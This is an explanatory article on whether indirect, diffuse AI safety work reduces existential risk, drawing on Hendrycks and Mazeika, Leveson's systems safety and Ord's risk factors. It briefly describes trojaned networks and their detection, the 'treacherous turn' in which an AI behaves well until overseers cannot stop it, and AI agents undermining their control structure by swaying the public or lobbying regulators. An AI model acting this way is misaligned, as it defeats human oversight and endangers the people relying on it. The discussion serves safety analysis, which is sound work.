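# Arguments that AI safety work reduces existential risk through diffuse and indirect factors

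## Direct and indirect ways to reduce catastrophic risk

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, and much of it concerns catastrophic harm. Much of this work identifies particular ways an AI system could go wrong and looks for ways to prevent them. Other work tries to improve the conditions in which people build and run AI systems, such as the cost of safety measures, the attitudes of developers, the security of computer networks or the quality of political judgement in a crisis. Its supporters argue that better conditions lower the overall chance of catastrophe, even if nobody can ever identify a specific disaster that the improvements prevented.

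An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to help researchers assess how their projects affect such risks, uses nearly the same definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) refers to catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider only extinction, because it is fairly concrete and most people readily agree that it matters. The wider definition suits indirect work better, since poor collective judgement or a breakdown of cooperation could plausibly leave people alive but stuck in a bad situation.

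*Alignment* has a narrower and a looser meaning. Critch and Krueger use it for the problem of making an AI system behave in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe alignment research more broadly as the search for techniques that ensure AI systems do not cause harm. Under the narrower meaning, plenty of safety work is not alignment work. For example, an alarm that goes off when an AI system acts strangely is useful whatever goals the system has. Dung and Mai add that the field has turned increasingly to defence in depth, the layering of several imperfect protections, because every alignment technique can fail under some conditions. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise argues against waiting for one brilliant idea.

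### A hidden fault and a cheap detector

A neural network with a *trojan* behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in its input, and then it reliably misbehaves. An attacker can plant a trojan by poisoning the training data or by editing the finished model. Neural Cleanse, a method that Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses optimisation to search for input patterns that could act as the trigger. It needs only a small set of clean examples to detect with high accuracy whether a network has a trojan. The patterns it finds do not look like the attacker's original trigger, but engineers can still use them to train the bad behaviour out of the network.

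*Anomaly detectors* are programs that flag inputs or events unlike anything a system normally meets. They could help to spot an intruder in a computer network, or an AI model that has begun to act oddly. Nobody can collect the important anomalies in advance, so Outlier Exposure, a method that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, trains the detector on a varied set of real-world outliers. The detector then does much better on kinds of anomaly it has never seen. Hendrycks and Mazeika report that the improvement holds across detectors, datasets and domains, and they stress that the method is simple and cheap, though they are assessing their own paper, so their claims call for some caution. Cheapness matters because future designers will weigh the cost of each safety feature against its benefit and leave out the expensive ones.

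Suppose both projects succeed. A developer runs Neural Cleanse on a model for drug design, finds a trojan that would have let an attacker bypass the safety locks, and removes it. The developer can identify the model, the fault and the date it was removed. If the attacker would otherwise have used the model to design a biological weapon, the credit is fairly easy to assign.

Outlier Exposure, meanwhile, makes detectors so cheap that every developer installs one. Over the following years, operators at dozens of companies notice odd behaviour a little sooner, investigate, and usually find a mundane cause. Perhaps one of those episodes would have become a disaster, but nobody knows which, because an episode stopped early looks much like one that would never have become serious. The paper's effect on that episode also depended on many other people's decisions. A manager agreed to install the detector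 because it cost so little, and an operator took the warning seriously because there were fewer false alarms. Even without the detector, a colleague might have noticed the problem.

### Direct effects and diffuse factors

A *direct effect* is a reduction in risk through a short causal chain from a piece of work to a specific failure it prevents. A *diffuse factor* is a background condition that changes the chance of many failures without being the identifiable cause of any one. Neural Cleanse has a direct effect in the drug-design story. The price of anomaly detectors is a diffuse factor, and so are a company's attitude to safety, the time pressure on its engineers and the size of its safety team. The philosopher Toby Ord's "existential risk factor", meaning anything that raises total existential risk, is a similar concept. Conditions like these are properties of a *sociotechnical system*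 (a technology together with the people, organisations, incentives and rules involved in building and running it) rather than of a model alone.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant illustrates the difference between direct and diffuse factors. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that a yellow maintenance tag covered the position lights for valves in the emergency feedwater lines, so the operators failed to notice that a critical valve was shut. The tag was a direct factor that an investigator can identify as contributing to this accident. The diffuse factor would be whatever allowed tags to cover indicator lights, perhaps loose maintenance routines or a badly arranged control room, and it would also have made other mishaps at the plant more likely.

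Most projects have both direct and diffuse effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika devised a questionnaire, the "x-risk sheet", with separate headings for the two kinds of effect, and they filled in both headings for Neural Cleanse and Outlier Exposure. They credit Neural Cleanse with diffuse benefits to inspection, preventative maintenance and transparency, and Outlier Exposure with directly helping to detect malicious use, colluding AI systems and unexpected goals. "Diffuse research" is therefore shorthand at best, because "diffuse" describes one way that work can have an effect, and a single paper can have effects in several ways.

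A long causal chain differs from a diffuse effect if someone can write down its links. Hendrycks and Mazeika's case for using machine learning in computer defence is one such chain. Better defences make cyberattacks less rewarding. Fewer large attacks, on power grids for instance, mean less political turbulence and make conflict between great powers less likely. States outside such a conflict have less reason to search for devastating new weapons, including AI weapons. Each step could be wrong, and three independent steps that are each 70% likely to hold will all hold only about a third of the time. But each step is a separate claim that a security researcher or a political scientist can examine. The effect of the price of anomaly detectors can't be checked step by step in this way, because it is spread over a great many possible accidents and is slight for each. The x-risk sheet blurs this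 difference by covering both kinds of effect in a single question about work that reduces risk "indirectly or diffusely".

A side effect is *unintended* if the researcher did not aim for it, whether it comes about directly or diffusely. Critch and Krueger discuss possible side effects for each of the 29 research directions they review, and they describe one chain in some detail. Researchers find a good way for one person to delegate tasks to one AI system. This breakthrough leads to the release of several such systems, each serving a different person or institution. The systems then interact with one another and with all those people in ways the designers never studied, and errors follow. The harm is unintended, but a reader can trace each step that leads to it. Other side effects are diffuse, and some are welcome. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, warns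 that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects. This is a good reason not to assume that diffuse effects are beneficial, since background conditions can get worse as well as better.

### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika take from general risk analysis a compact way to describe what a piece of safety work might change:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and in the equation it stands for how severe and common that danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how easily that contact damages them. For car crashes, driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability.

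The equation is notional and isn't meant for calculating risk from three numbers. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that "×" "merely indicates interaction", meaning that the value of changing one term depends on the others. For example, a seatbelt is very useful on a fast road but useless in a parked car. UNDRR's *Disaster risk*, an entry in the official terminology of the UN's disaster-reduction office, similarly calls risk a "function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity" without specifying the function. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* describes risk as the consequence of an interaction between a hazard and whatever makes people and places exposed and vulnerable.

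Hendrycks and Mazeika say the equation is not arithmetic, but then they treat it as arithmetic. They extend it by dividing by the "ability to cope", observe that this ability may be zero once people lose control of a strong AI system, and conclude from the equation that existential risks are limitlessly great. Their underlying point is sound and needs no division: recovery normally limits the damage from a disaster, and by definition nobody recovers from an existential one.

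They also use the equation to sort AI safety research into four areas, each of which acts on a different part of it.

| Research area | What it tries to do | Term it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Make systems withstand attackers, unusual situations and rare extreme events | Vulnerability |
| Monitoring | Identify hazards such as malicious use, hidden functions and unexpected goals | Exposure |
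| Alignment | Make models themselves less hazardous, for example less dishonest or less inclined to seek power | Hazard |
| Systemic safety | Improve the surroundings of AI systems, including computer defence, leaders' decisions and cooperation | All three |

Diffuse factors fit most naturally under systemic safety, but they also appear in other categories. Trojan detection and anomaly detection both count as monitoring, although one was the example of a direct effect and the other of a diffuse factor. Neural Cleanse also fits more than one category, since removing a trojan eliminates a hazard as well as reducing exposure to it.

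Authors also differ on where the boundaries between the terms lie. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) reserves "hazard" for attributes of the AI system itself and uses "vulnerability" for the level of preparedness to avoid and mitigate the danger. Under those definitions, a careless company culture would presumably count as a vulnerability, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika call it a systemic hazard. Which term a factor falls under should matter little. Hendrycks's 2024 textbook (AISES) still has a section on each of the four areas.

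### Counterfactual impact

The equation describes what a piece of work could change. How much credit the work deserves depends on what would have happened without it. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between the world with the work and the world without it, which for present purposes comes to:

Impact = P(catastrophe without the work) − P(catastrophe with the work)

The benefit of safety work depends on what would have happened without it. If another team would have published the same method two years later, the original paper gets credit only for two years of earlier use. Ordinary progress in AI can also deliver some of the benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the accuracy of image-recognition models against their skill at detecting anomalies and find a correlation, so a model may become better at detection simply because it has improved overall. They want safety researchers to claim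 only the improvement beyond what would have come "by default". Their own statement that an early start gave the field more mature anomaly detection "than would have existed otherwise" is the right kind of claim by that standard, though they do not estimate how much more mature.

Future AI systems might also make today's work redundant, and the x-risk sheet has a question about this. For trojans, Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that human-level AI will not automatically be able to find them, because unaided people cannot find them even in current networks.

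All of this applies to direct factors too. If another tool would have caught the trojan in the drug-design model a day later, before any attacker used it, then Neural Cleanse did not prevent an attack. A short causal chain makes an effect easy to trace, but tracing it is not enough to show what would have happened otherwise.

The benefits of diffuse factors are also hard to confirm from a track record. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 uses of AI each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, and that detectors cut this chance to 0.8%. The expected number of failures falls from 1 to 0.8, which is a large improvement by most standards. But there would be no failures at all about 45% of the time with the detectors and 37% of the time without them, so a record with no failures is very little evidence about whether the detectors helped.

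Anyone arguing for indirect safety work has to answer three separate questions: whether a factor matters to the risk, whether research can change it, and whether anyone could tell. Conflict between great powers may matter enormously, while a machine learning paper does almost nothing to reduce it. Research has improved anomaly detectors, but that doesn't mean better detectors will have much effect on humanity's survival. In the invented example, the detectors matter and research supplied them, but their effect would still be hard to see in the accident record.

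## The argument from systems safety, premise by premise

Hendrycks and Mazeika think it simplistic to demand that every safety project reduce risk directly. They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in places such as chemical plants and aircraft, where many people and machines interact. Their argument has four premises:

1. Accidents in complex systems arise from many interacting factors, including background conditions that nobody would single out as the cause.
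2. The development and use of AI is a complex system of this kind.
3. Research can change some of these factors.
4. The changes lower risk on balance.

If all four premises are true, some research lowers the risk of catastrophe without fixing any specific failure, and a funder who insists on a direct link will turn down useful work. The argument depends on the second premise more than it first appears to, because engineers drew the first premise from accidents that an AI catastrophe would have to resemble. The argument doesn't show that indirect work is better than direct work, or that any particular indirect project helps.

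### Why engineers distrust root causes

The first premise comes mainly from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Accident investigators have traditionally worked backwards along a chain of events until they reach a "root cause". Leveson (2012) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that the stopping point is arbitrary. Investigators may stop at a familiar kind of event, at the first problem they know how to fix, at a person whose reasons they can't trace, or at a cause that won't embarrass anyone important.

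In June 1972 a cargo door on an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot, who had taught himself to steer with the engines alone, landed safely. The incident showed that a badly closed door could look properly closed from outside and that the cockpit warning could fail. Investigators recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler and decided it only had to stop handlers from forcing the door. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.

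The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge shows how causes interact. The ship left port with its bow doors open because the crewman who should have closed them was asleep, and 193 people died. But a sister ship had once crossed safely from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The *Herald*'s speed and the shallow water also contributed, as did its undivided car deck, which let the floodwater run to one side.

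In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and the escaping gas killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates. The company and the Indian government blamed a worker who had washed out some pipes without inserting a safety disk to back up the valves. But managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration to save money, then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to suit the warmer tank. They had also halved the maintenance and operating staff. The siren sounded twenty to thirty times a week, so nobody could tell a real alert from a routine one. Leveson concludes that if someone had inserted the disk that day, something else would have triggered an accident. Nobody can test that claim about a single plant, but a similar leak the year before makes it plausible.

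These cases are strong evidence against ending an accident investigation at the nearest human error. In Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents*, Leveson and the social scientist Sidney Dekker compare companies that do so to players of "whack-a-mole", because the companies replace a faulty valve without asking how the bad design passed review. The cases are weaker evidence that background conditions matter more than identifiable faults. The DC-10 had a specific design flaw, and a specific modification removed the hazard. Leveson also sees no principled basis for separating "direct" causes from "contributory" ones, which is a problem for a questionnaire that lists them under separate headings. The difference between them is probably one of degree.

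Hendrycks and Mazeika add that modern systems are full of feedback loops and circular causes, which requiring a direct link would exclude. This is a fair objection to short causal stories, but researchers can still analyze systems with feedback, as epidemiologists do when they forecast outbreaks. A researcher whose work acts through a feedback loop should still explain how that loop works.

### Causes that only show up in large numbers

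Supporters of indirect work often compare it with familiar cases. Avoiding cigarettes is clearly a good way to avoid cancer, though smoking doesn't guarantee cancer and a smoker who gets it can't be certain that smoking caused it. Greater national wealth reduces child mortality, though nobody can credit a particular child's survival to it. Cutting greenhouse emissions reduces the number of extreme storms, though nobody can say that climate change caused a particular hurricane.

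In all of these cases people can observe the outcome repeatedly. Epidemiologists compared large numbers of smokers with large numbers of non-smokers. Economists have child mortality figures from many countries over many decades, though it still takes work to separate the effect of wealth from that of vaccines or schooling. Hurricanes are the closest match to AI, because severe ones are fairly rare and so climate scientists rely heavily on physics. They can simulate the weather with and without the extra warming. Nobody has an equally reliable model of how a company's attitude to safety affects what its AI systems do.

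A railway example has the same structure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* reports that in one seven-year period of the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 American railway workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains by hand. Managers blamed workers' errors. When the government outlawed the practice, the death rate fell. Changing the conditions of work reduced deaths after blaming individuals had failed to do so, and the effect was easy to see because the deaths had numbered in the thousands.

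The comparisons show that a condition can matter enormously without being the identifiable cause of any one event, but they don't help determine which conditions matter for AI. Supporters accept that they can't run the equivalent comparison for existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to make observations after one. They rely instead on factors that have proved useful across other dangerous industries.

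This raises the objection that a sufficiently bad AI catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it. Engineers learnt much of what they know about accidents by investigating past ones, and the American aviation regulator ordered changes to every DC-10 only after the Paris crash. One reply draws on *Safety III* (2026), a restatement of the systems approach, which argues that safety work has never been primarily retrospective and that its main emphasis has always been on preventing losses. Another reply is that disasters tend to have precursors. The Windsor incident preceded the Paris crash, and a smaller leak preceded Bhopal. Lesser AI failures could also serve as warnings.

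McDonnell Douglas and Union Carbide both had warnings and didn't act on them, which weakens this reply. An AI catastrophe may also come without warning. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. The first premise still holds as a description of how accidents happen, but people would have to apply it to an AI catastrophe before they had seen one.

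### Is AI development that kind of system?

Leveson's approach treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a government department, has to keep a process within safe limits. It needs information about the process, a reasonably accurate model of it, a sensible way to choose what to do, and the means to do it. Accidents happen when control fails, sometimes while every component works as intended. In her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about.

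Several people have now applied this method to AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that it can identify causal factors that less structured analysis may miss. He also found that the companies building the most advanced models don't describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote a set of AI-specific prompts for analysts and tested them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. A 2026 essay that borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, extends the map upwards from the AI agent to the company's leaders, and then to regulators, courts and the public. It describes what could go wrong with information or action at each level, such as someone falsifying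 a company's logs or a regulator lacking the staff to interpret them.

These exercises are strong evidence that AI companies are complex sociotechnical systems. They also show that analysts can apply the method to AI and get results that look sensible, but they don't yet show that using it prevents accidents.

A more serious objection is that engineers developed systems theory for machines less capable than the people in charge of them. A chemical plant can't devise a way around an inspection. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their framework applies to AI systems that match or exceed human intelligence, and they add that there can't yet be evidence that it does. Their analysis also leaves out systems that have many AI agents, modify themselves or have no single controller. The 2026 essay adds that an AI agent could in principle act on any level of the structure that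 is supposed to control it. For example, it might sway public opinion or lobby a regulator. Automated research could also leave fewer human staff to notice and report problems.

The essay responds by treating the whole structure as something to defend against an adversary, and loss of control as a series of breaches with chances to intervene between them. That seems right if control erodes gradually, but it is less reassuring if a single breach is enough to lose control. In either case, people in ordinary organisations with budgets and deadlines still decide which models to train, how to test them and when to release them. The second premise is well supported for those decisions but much weaker for whatever happens after people have lost control.

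### How research could change the conditions

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose several ways that work done now could affect AI systems that don't yet exist. One is to build safety in early. The designers of many early internet protocols gave little thought to security, and the resulting problems still affect users. The paper cites a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition* by F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, for an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding features later costs more and is sometimes impossible.

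The 75% figure counts decisions and doesn't measure how much of the risk they determine. It also comes from a report on aircraft, which are much harder to redesign than software. People also make early decisions when they know least. *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development* (2017) points out that designers typically make early choices assuming they can meet the other requirements, and find out only later whether they were right. Fleming and Leveson (2018), in *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, agree that safety belongs in a design from its conception, but they see the weakness of existing analytical tools as the main barrier. Early AI safety research may therefore strongly influence a design that nobody ends up using.

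Research can also reduce risk by changing costs, even without producing a perfect defence. It can make safety features such as anomaly detectors cheaper, and it can remove vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability removed makes an attack more expensive, so fewer people attempt one and the attempts are weaker.

Researchers can also prepare for a crisis. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Leaders have no time to invent a safety method then, so they use one that exists. If anomaly detection were already simple and reliable, a government could write it into regulation within weeks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly offer policymakers tools to prepare for a future loss of control. They note that a Californian law and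 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already address this risk.

However, Friedman was an advocate making an observation about politics, and bad ideas can be available in a crisis too. His remark also assumes that people survive the crisis with enough power left to act.

To help researchers choose among problems, Hendrycks and Mazeika rate each one from one to three dots on three criteria. *Importance* is how much risk would fall if researchers made substantial progress. *Neglectedness* is how little attention the problem gets. *Tractability* is how much progress extra resources would buy. Here are the ratings for the three problems they file under systemic safety:

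| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning to improve leaders' knowledge and judgement ("epistemics") | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI (systems skilled at cooperating with people and each other) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The paper describes these ratings as rough estimates that are likely to change. The neglectedness ratings are the most likely to have become outdated since 2022. The ratings also don't favour work just because it is indirect. Research on making AI models honest, which the paper counts as alignment, scores three, three and two. Among the systemic problems, the most important one is the hardest to make progress on. If that pattern is real, the third premise is weakest for the factors that matter most.

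Competition is a further difficulty, because a company that spends money on safety may fall behind a rival that spends it on making its models more capable, and the rival may then set the standard for everyone. The managers at Bhopal knew that the operating manual required refrigeration, but they turned it off because the plant was losing money. Hendrycks and Mazeika include a question about competitive pressure in the x-risk sheet. They treat a method that such pressure would squeeze out as probably unviable "without firm regulations to require it", and they prefer methods that cost so little that a company gains almost nothing by dropping them. An anomaly detector can meet that standard, but a six-month delay to test a model can't, because delay is inherently expensive. The railway example is a better guide for expensive precautions, because the law bound every company at once. But in that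 case legislators did the decisive work, and researchers at most made it easier for them.

### Keeping indirect work on course

The fourth premise, that the changes do more good than harm, is the hardest to establish, and research can raise risk in several ways. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work hastens catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies. His criticism applies at least as strongly to direct work as to indirect work, and it is a reason to favour indirect work that reduces vulnerability.

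Indirect projects are especially prone to drifting from their original purpose, as their own supporters concede. Suppose a group studies anomaly detection because it might one day catch an AI system with unexpected goals. Progress on that is hard to measure, so the group adopts a benchmark of unusual photographs. The benchmark attracts students who have never thought much about catastrophe. Five years later the group has excellent scores and well-regarded papers, but its methods may be no use for detecting unexpected goals, even though nobody made a bad decision along the way. A project aimed at one specific failure could drift too, but someone would probably notice sooner that the failure was still there.

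Supporters' remedy is for researchers and funders who care about existential risk to stay involved and keep checking that the work is relevant. This is sensible, but it makes the benefit depend on a fairly small group continuing to pay attention. It also softens the argument's original complaint about asking "How does this reduce existential risk?" Asking that question is how researchers detect drift, and a field that stopped asking it for fear of excluding indirect work would lose its best check. Supporters still want an account of how the research connects to the risk, but they don't think it has to be short.

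### Should the field spread its bets?

Even someone who accepts all four premises has to decide how much indirect work a field should do. Supporters recommend a broad mixture of approaches, which they compare to the way investors spread their money. They argue that nobody knows what the most dangerous AI systems will look like, so a field that puts everything into its favourite approach is left with nothing if that approach fails.

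One critic replied that the comparison is mistaken. Investors accept a lower average return in exchange for less variance, but someone trying to minimise the chance of extinction has no reason to make that trade. A project that will certainly cut the risk by 1 percentage point is worth as much as one with an even chance of cutting it by 2 points or not at all.

The critic is right about variance. But a mixture can also have the higher average, depending on how quickly good opportunities run out in each kind of work. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, with *D* doing direct work and *I* doing indirect work. Direct work reduces risk twice as much as indirect work done by the same number of people, and the total reduction is the sum of the two. The table gives this total, in percentage points, under three invented assumptions about returns.

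| Returns to extra researchers | Reduction in risk | 100 direct | 80 direct, 20 indirect | 50 direct, 50 indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.02*D* + 0.01*I* | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Diminishing | 0.2√*D* + 0.1√*I* | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| Increasing | 0.0002*D*² + 0.0001*I*² | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.75 |

With constant returns, everyone should do direct work. With diminishing returns, the last few direct researchers add so little that they would achieve more as the first few indirect ones, and the 80/20 split is the best possible. With increasing returns, a team is not very useful until it is large, so dividing it is a serious mistake.

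The critic suspected that returns increase at first and diminish later, because doing research alone in a field is very hard. AI safety was so small in 2022 that it might not have reached the point of diminishing returns. Alignment methods might also reduce risk only once they are fully mature, which would again favour concentration.

Supporters also have an argument that doesn't depend on variance. They think safety factors multiply, so neglecting one in effect sets it to zero. Zero is an exaggeration, because companies have some security and some concern for safety without researchers' help. But when factors multiply, improving the weakest one does help most. Suppose the chance of a safe outcome is 0.9 (for good technical methods) times 0.3 (for companies' willingness to use them), or 0.27. Adding 0.1 to the factor for methods raises the chance to 0.30, while adding 0.1 to the factor for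 willingness raises it to 0.36. A field with strong methods that companies ignore should work on getting companies to use them, even if developing better methods is more interesting.

Supporters and the critic agree that one benefit of variety is that working in several areas shows where progress is possible. For example, supporters complained in 2022 that safety researchers had spent too long on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, while the wider field was making faster progress with models trained on large collections of text and images. Reinforcement learning has since become a major part of how companies train their leading models. If the safety field had moved everyone out of reinforcement learning in 2022, it would soon have had to move many of them back.

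## Ord's existential risk factors

Systems safety helps engineers find the background conditions that make accidents more likely, but it gives funders no common unit for comparing those conditions with each other or with the dangers themselves. Toby Ord proposed such a unit in chapter 6 of *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term future. Research on the global burden of disease inspired him. Researchers in that field divide ill health into causes such as cancer and heart attacks, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked.

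Existential risk has separate sources, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. An *existential risk factor* raises the total risk, whether or not it could itself cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's main example is war between great powers. Such a war might not end humanity by itself, but it could push governments to build or use nuclear and biological weapons, and it would make it harder for them to cooperate against other threats. A *security factor* lowers the total risk, and Ord suggests that better education might be one. He advises looking for risk factors among things that put stress on humanity or its ability to make good decisions.

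### Measuring a factor

Ord measures a factor by how much total risk would fall if the factor dropped from its present level to its minimum. If X is an existential catastrophe in the next century and f is the level of the factor, then:

Contribution = Pr(X | f = present level) − Pr(X | f = minimum)

Ord puts the total risk over the century at one in six. Speaking to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview, he imagined a button that would rule out great-power war, and guessed that pressing it would remove about a tenth of that risk:

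1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points

The total would fall from 16.7% to 15%. Ord thinks all natural risks together, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, add up to little more than one in 10,000, so by his estimates war contributes over a hundred times as much. He observed that people worried about existential risk tended to welcome an asteroid researcher as a colleague but treat someone working on world peace as an outsider. His measure suggests they had this backwards, at least in terms of the size of the problem.

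The numbers are guesses, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* cites Ord's caution that each estimate in the book could easily be three times too high or too low. If the one-in-six figure were off by that much, a tenth of it could be between about 0.6 and 5 percentage points. The level of a factor also changes over time. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had increased the risk of nuclear war, while progress on carbon emissions had reduced the risk from climate change.

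Ord attributes the 1.7 points to the current threat of great-power war, and he counts the Cold War as a possible example of such a war. Fear of war makes governments build weapons and distrust each other even if they never fight. A treaty that made war less likely but left the fear in place would therefore reduce existential risk by less than we would expect from Ord's estimate.

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* questions whether the two categories differ meaningfully. It argues that if a factor makes catastrophe more probable, then by the rules of probability a catastrophe also makes the factor more probable, so the relation is symmetrical. It adds that one thing can belong to both categories, as climate change may. Ord would agree, since he gives climate change about a one in 1,000 chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe and guesses that it contributes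 between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor. But the symmetry holds only for correlation, and Ord's button has an effect only if the factor causes some of the risk. Sales of bomb shelters probably rise with the danger of war, for example, but banning shelters wouldn't make war less likely.

The measure also counts every existential catastrophe as equally bad. *Total existential risk* points out that this is wrong for a catastrophe that creates enormous suffering as well as destroying humanity's potential. The measure also penalises a technology such as AI, which adds to existential risk but could help humanity fulfil that potential. Tobias Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019) applies a similar idea to *s-risks*, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He counts a condition as a risk factor if it would make a disaster more likely or more severe. Poor governance is one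 because it would hamper the response to a disaster it did not cause.

### Small changes and overlapping factors

Few people can reduce a factor to its minimum, so someone choosing a project needs to know how much risk falls for a small change from the present level. This is the slope of the curve relating risk to the factor. A factor can contribute a lot to risk and still have almost no slope at its present level. Suppose a legislature is so polarised that it can't pass any law on dangerous technology. Ending polarisation would help enormously, but reducing it by 5% might leave the legislature just as stuck. If the legislature were instead two votes short of a majority, the same 5% reduction could be enough to pass a law.

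The contributions of several factors also need not add up to the total risk. Ord explains that factors overlap, so eliminating one changes the effect of eliminating the next. Here are two invented cases in which war and distrust between governments together create a 4% risk.

| How the factors combine | Risk with both | Risk without war | Risk without distrust | Risk without either | Sum of the two contributions |
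|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs both | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 points |
| Either is nearly enough | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0% | 2 points |

In the top row, peace researchers and diplomats can each truthfully say that their factor accounts for all the risk, so their claims add up to twice the risk that exists. In the bottom row, both factors look rather unimportant, although solving both problems would remove all the risk. Funders therefore can't treat these contributions as shares that add up to the total risk.

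Ord is also wary of stories in which two disasters strike together. Two independent events with a 1% chance each have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding. He thinks a factor is more likely to matter by raising one of the largest risks. For example, he speculates that ordinary climate change might strain governments enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. Since he puts those risks at one in ten and one in 30, that increase would account for about 1.2 percentage points, slightly more than the top of his range for climate change. He described these numbers as a sketch and invited others to improve on them.

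### How Ord's factors differ from those of systems safety

Engineers can use Leveson's methods to list things to change in one plant, company or industry, such as an alarm threshold or a reporting line, without estimating probabilities. Ord measures existential risk to all of humanity over a century, in percentage points, because he wants to help people decide which problems deserve attention. A funder can use his measure to see that war matters more than asteroids, but it doesn't identify specific steps a diplomat should take.

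A risk factor also needn't be diffuse. If a great-power war led to a nuclear exchange that destroyed civilisation, any survivors could easily identify the war as a cause. Sloppy maintenance at a chemical plant is diffuse but contributes practically nothing to existential risk. Safety culture at a company that builds the most capable AI models could plausibly be both diffuse and a risk factor. Ord's concept shows that indirect causes can be large enough to matter, and Leveson's work suggests how they operate, but neither establishes that safety culture is one of those large causes.

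### Why a big factor can be a poor place to work

Ord calls his own idea "a dangerous observation". He told Wiblin and colleagues that people who had cared about specific, neglected risks might drift into generic good causes that everyone already supports. They might pick a small factor, or a big one that almost everything in society has some effect on, where one more person makes very little difference. Koehler suggested that motivated reasoning would make this worse, because people could justify whatever they already wanted to work on.

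On Ord's figures, removing one ten-thousandth of great-power war's contribution to existential risk would reduce total existential risk by as much as removing a sixtieth of all natural risk. Removing a ten-thousandth of the danger of war would be a remarkable result for a small research group, while a good telescope survey might well find a sixtieth of the remaining dangerous asteroids. 80,000 Hours' *Great power war* accepts that it is hard to imagine one individual influencing events on this scale, but still ranks the problem among the most pressing and considers some opportunities highly promising. These two views are compatible if the promising opportunities are specific ones, such as a better crisis hotline.

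*A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord for including risk factors and security factors but complains that he hardly tries to estimate tractability. He instead uses a rule that, when nobody knows which risks are more tractable, each should get resources in proportion to its contribution to the total risk. The critique traces this rule to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which states it as a conjecture without proof. The rule would work even less well for factors than for risks, since overlapping contributions can add up to more than the total. The critique suggests investing first in *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from a disaster, because stocks of food and medicine are useful whichever disaster comes. That avoids some of the guesswork, but this kind of resilience offers little protection against an AI system that is actively keeping people from regaining control.

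Ord expressed a related doubt about economic growth. Asked in a 2020 interview whether growth was good or bad for the long-term future, he said he didn't know, and that it was the wrong question for people trying to protect that future. He called the effect second-order and thought that, whether good or bad, it would be small compared with the effect of working directly on existential risk. This is compatible with his book's listing global economic stagnation as a risk factor, because a worldwide standstill is a much bigger change than slightly faster or slower growth and could be harmful even if a small change in growth made no difference.

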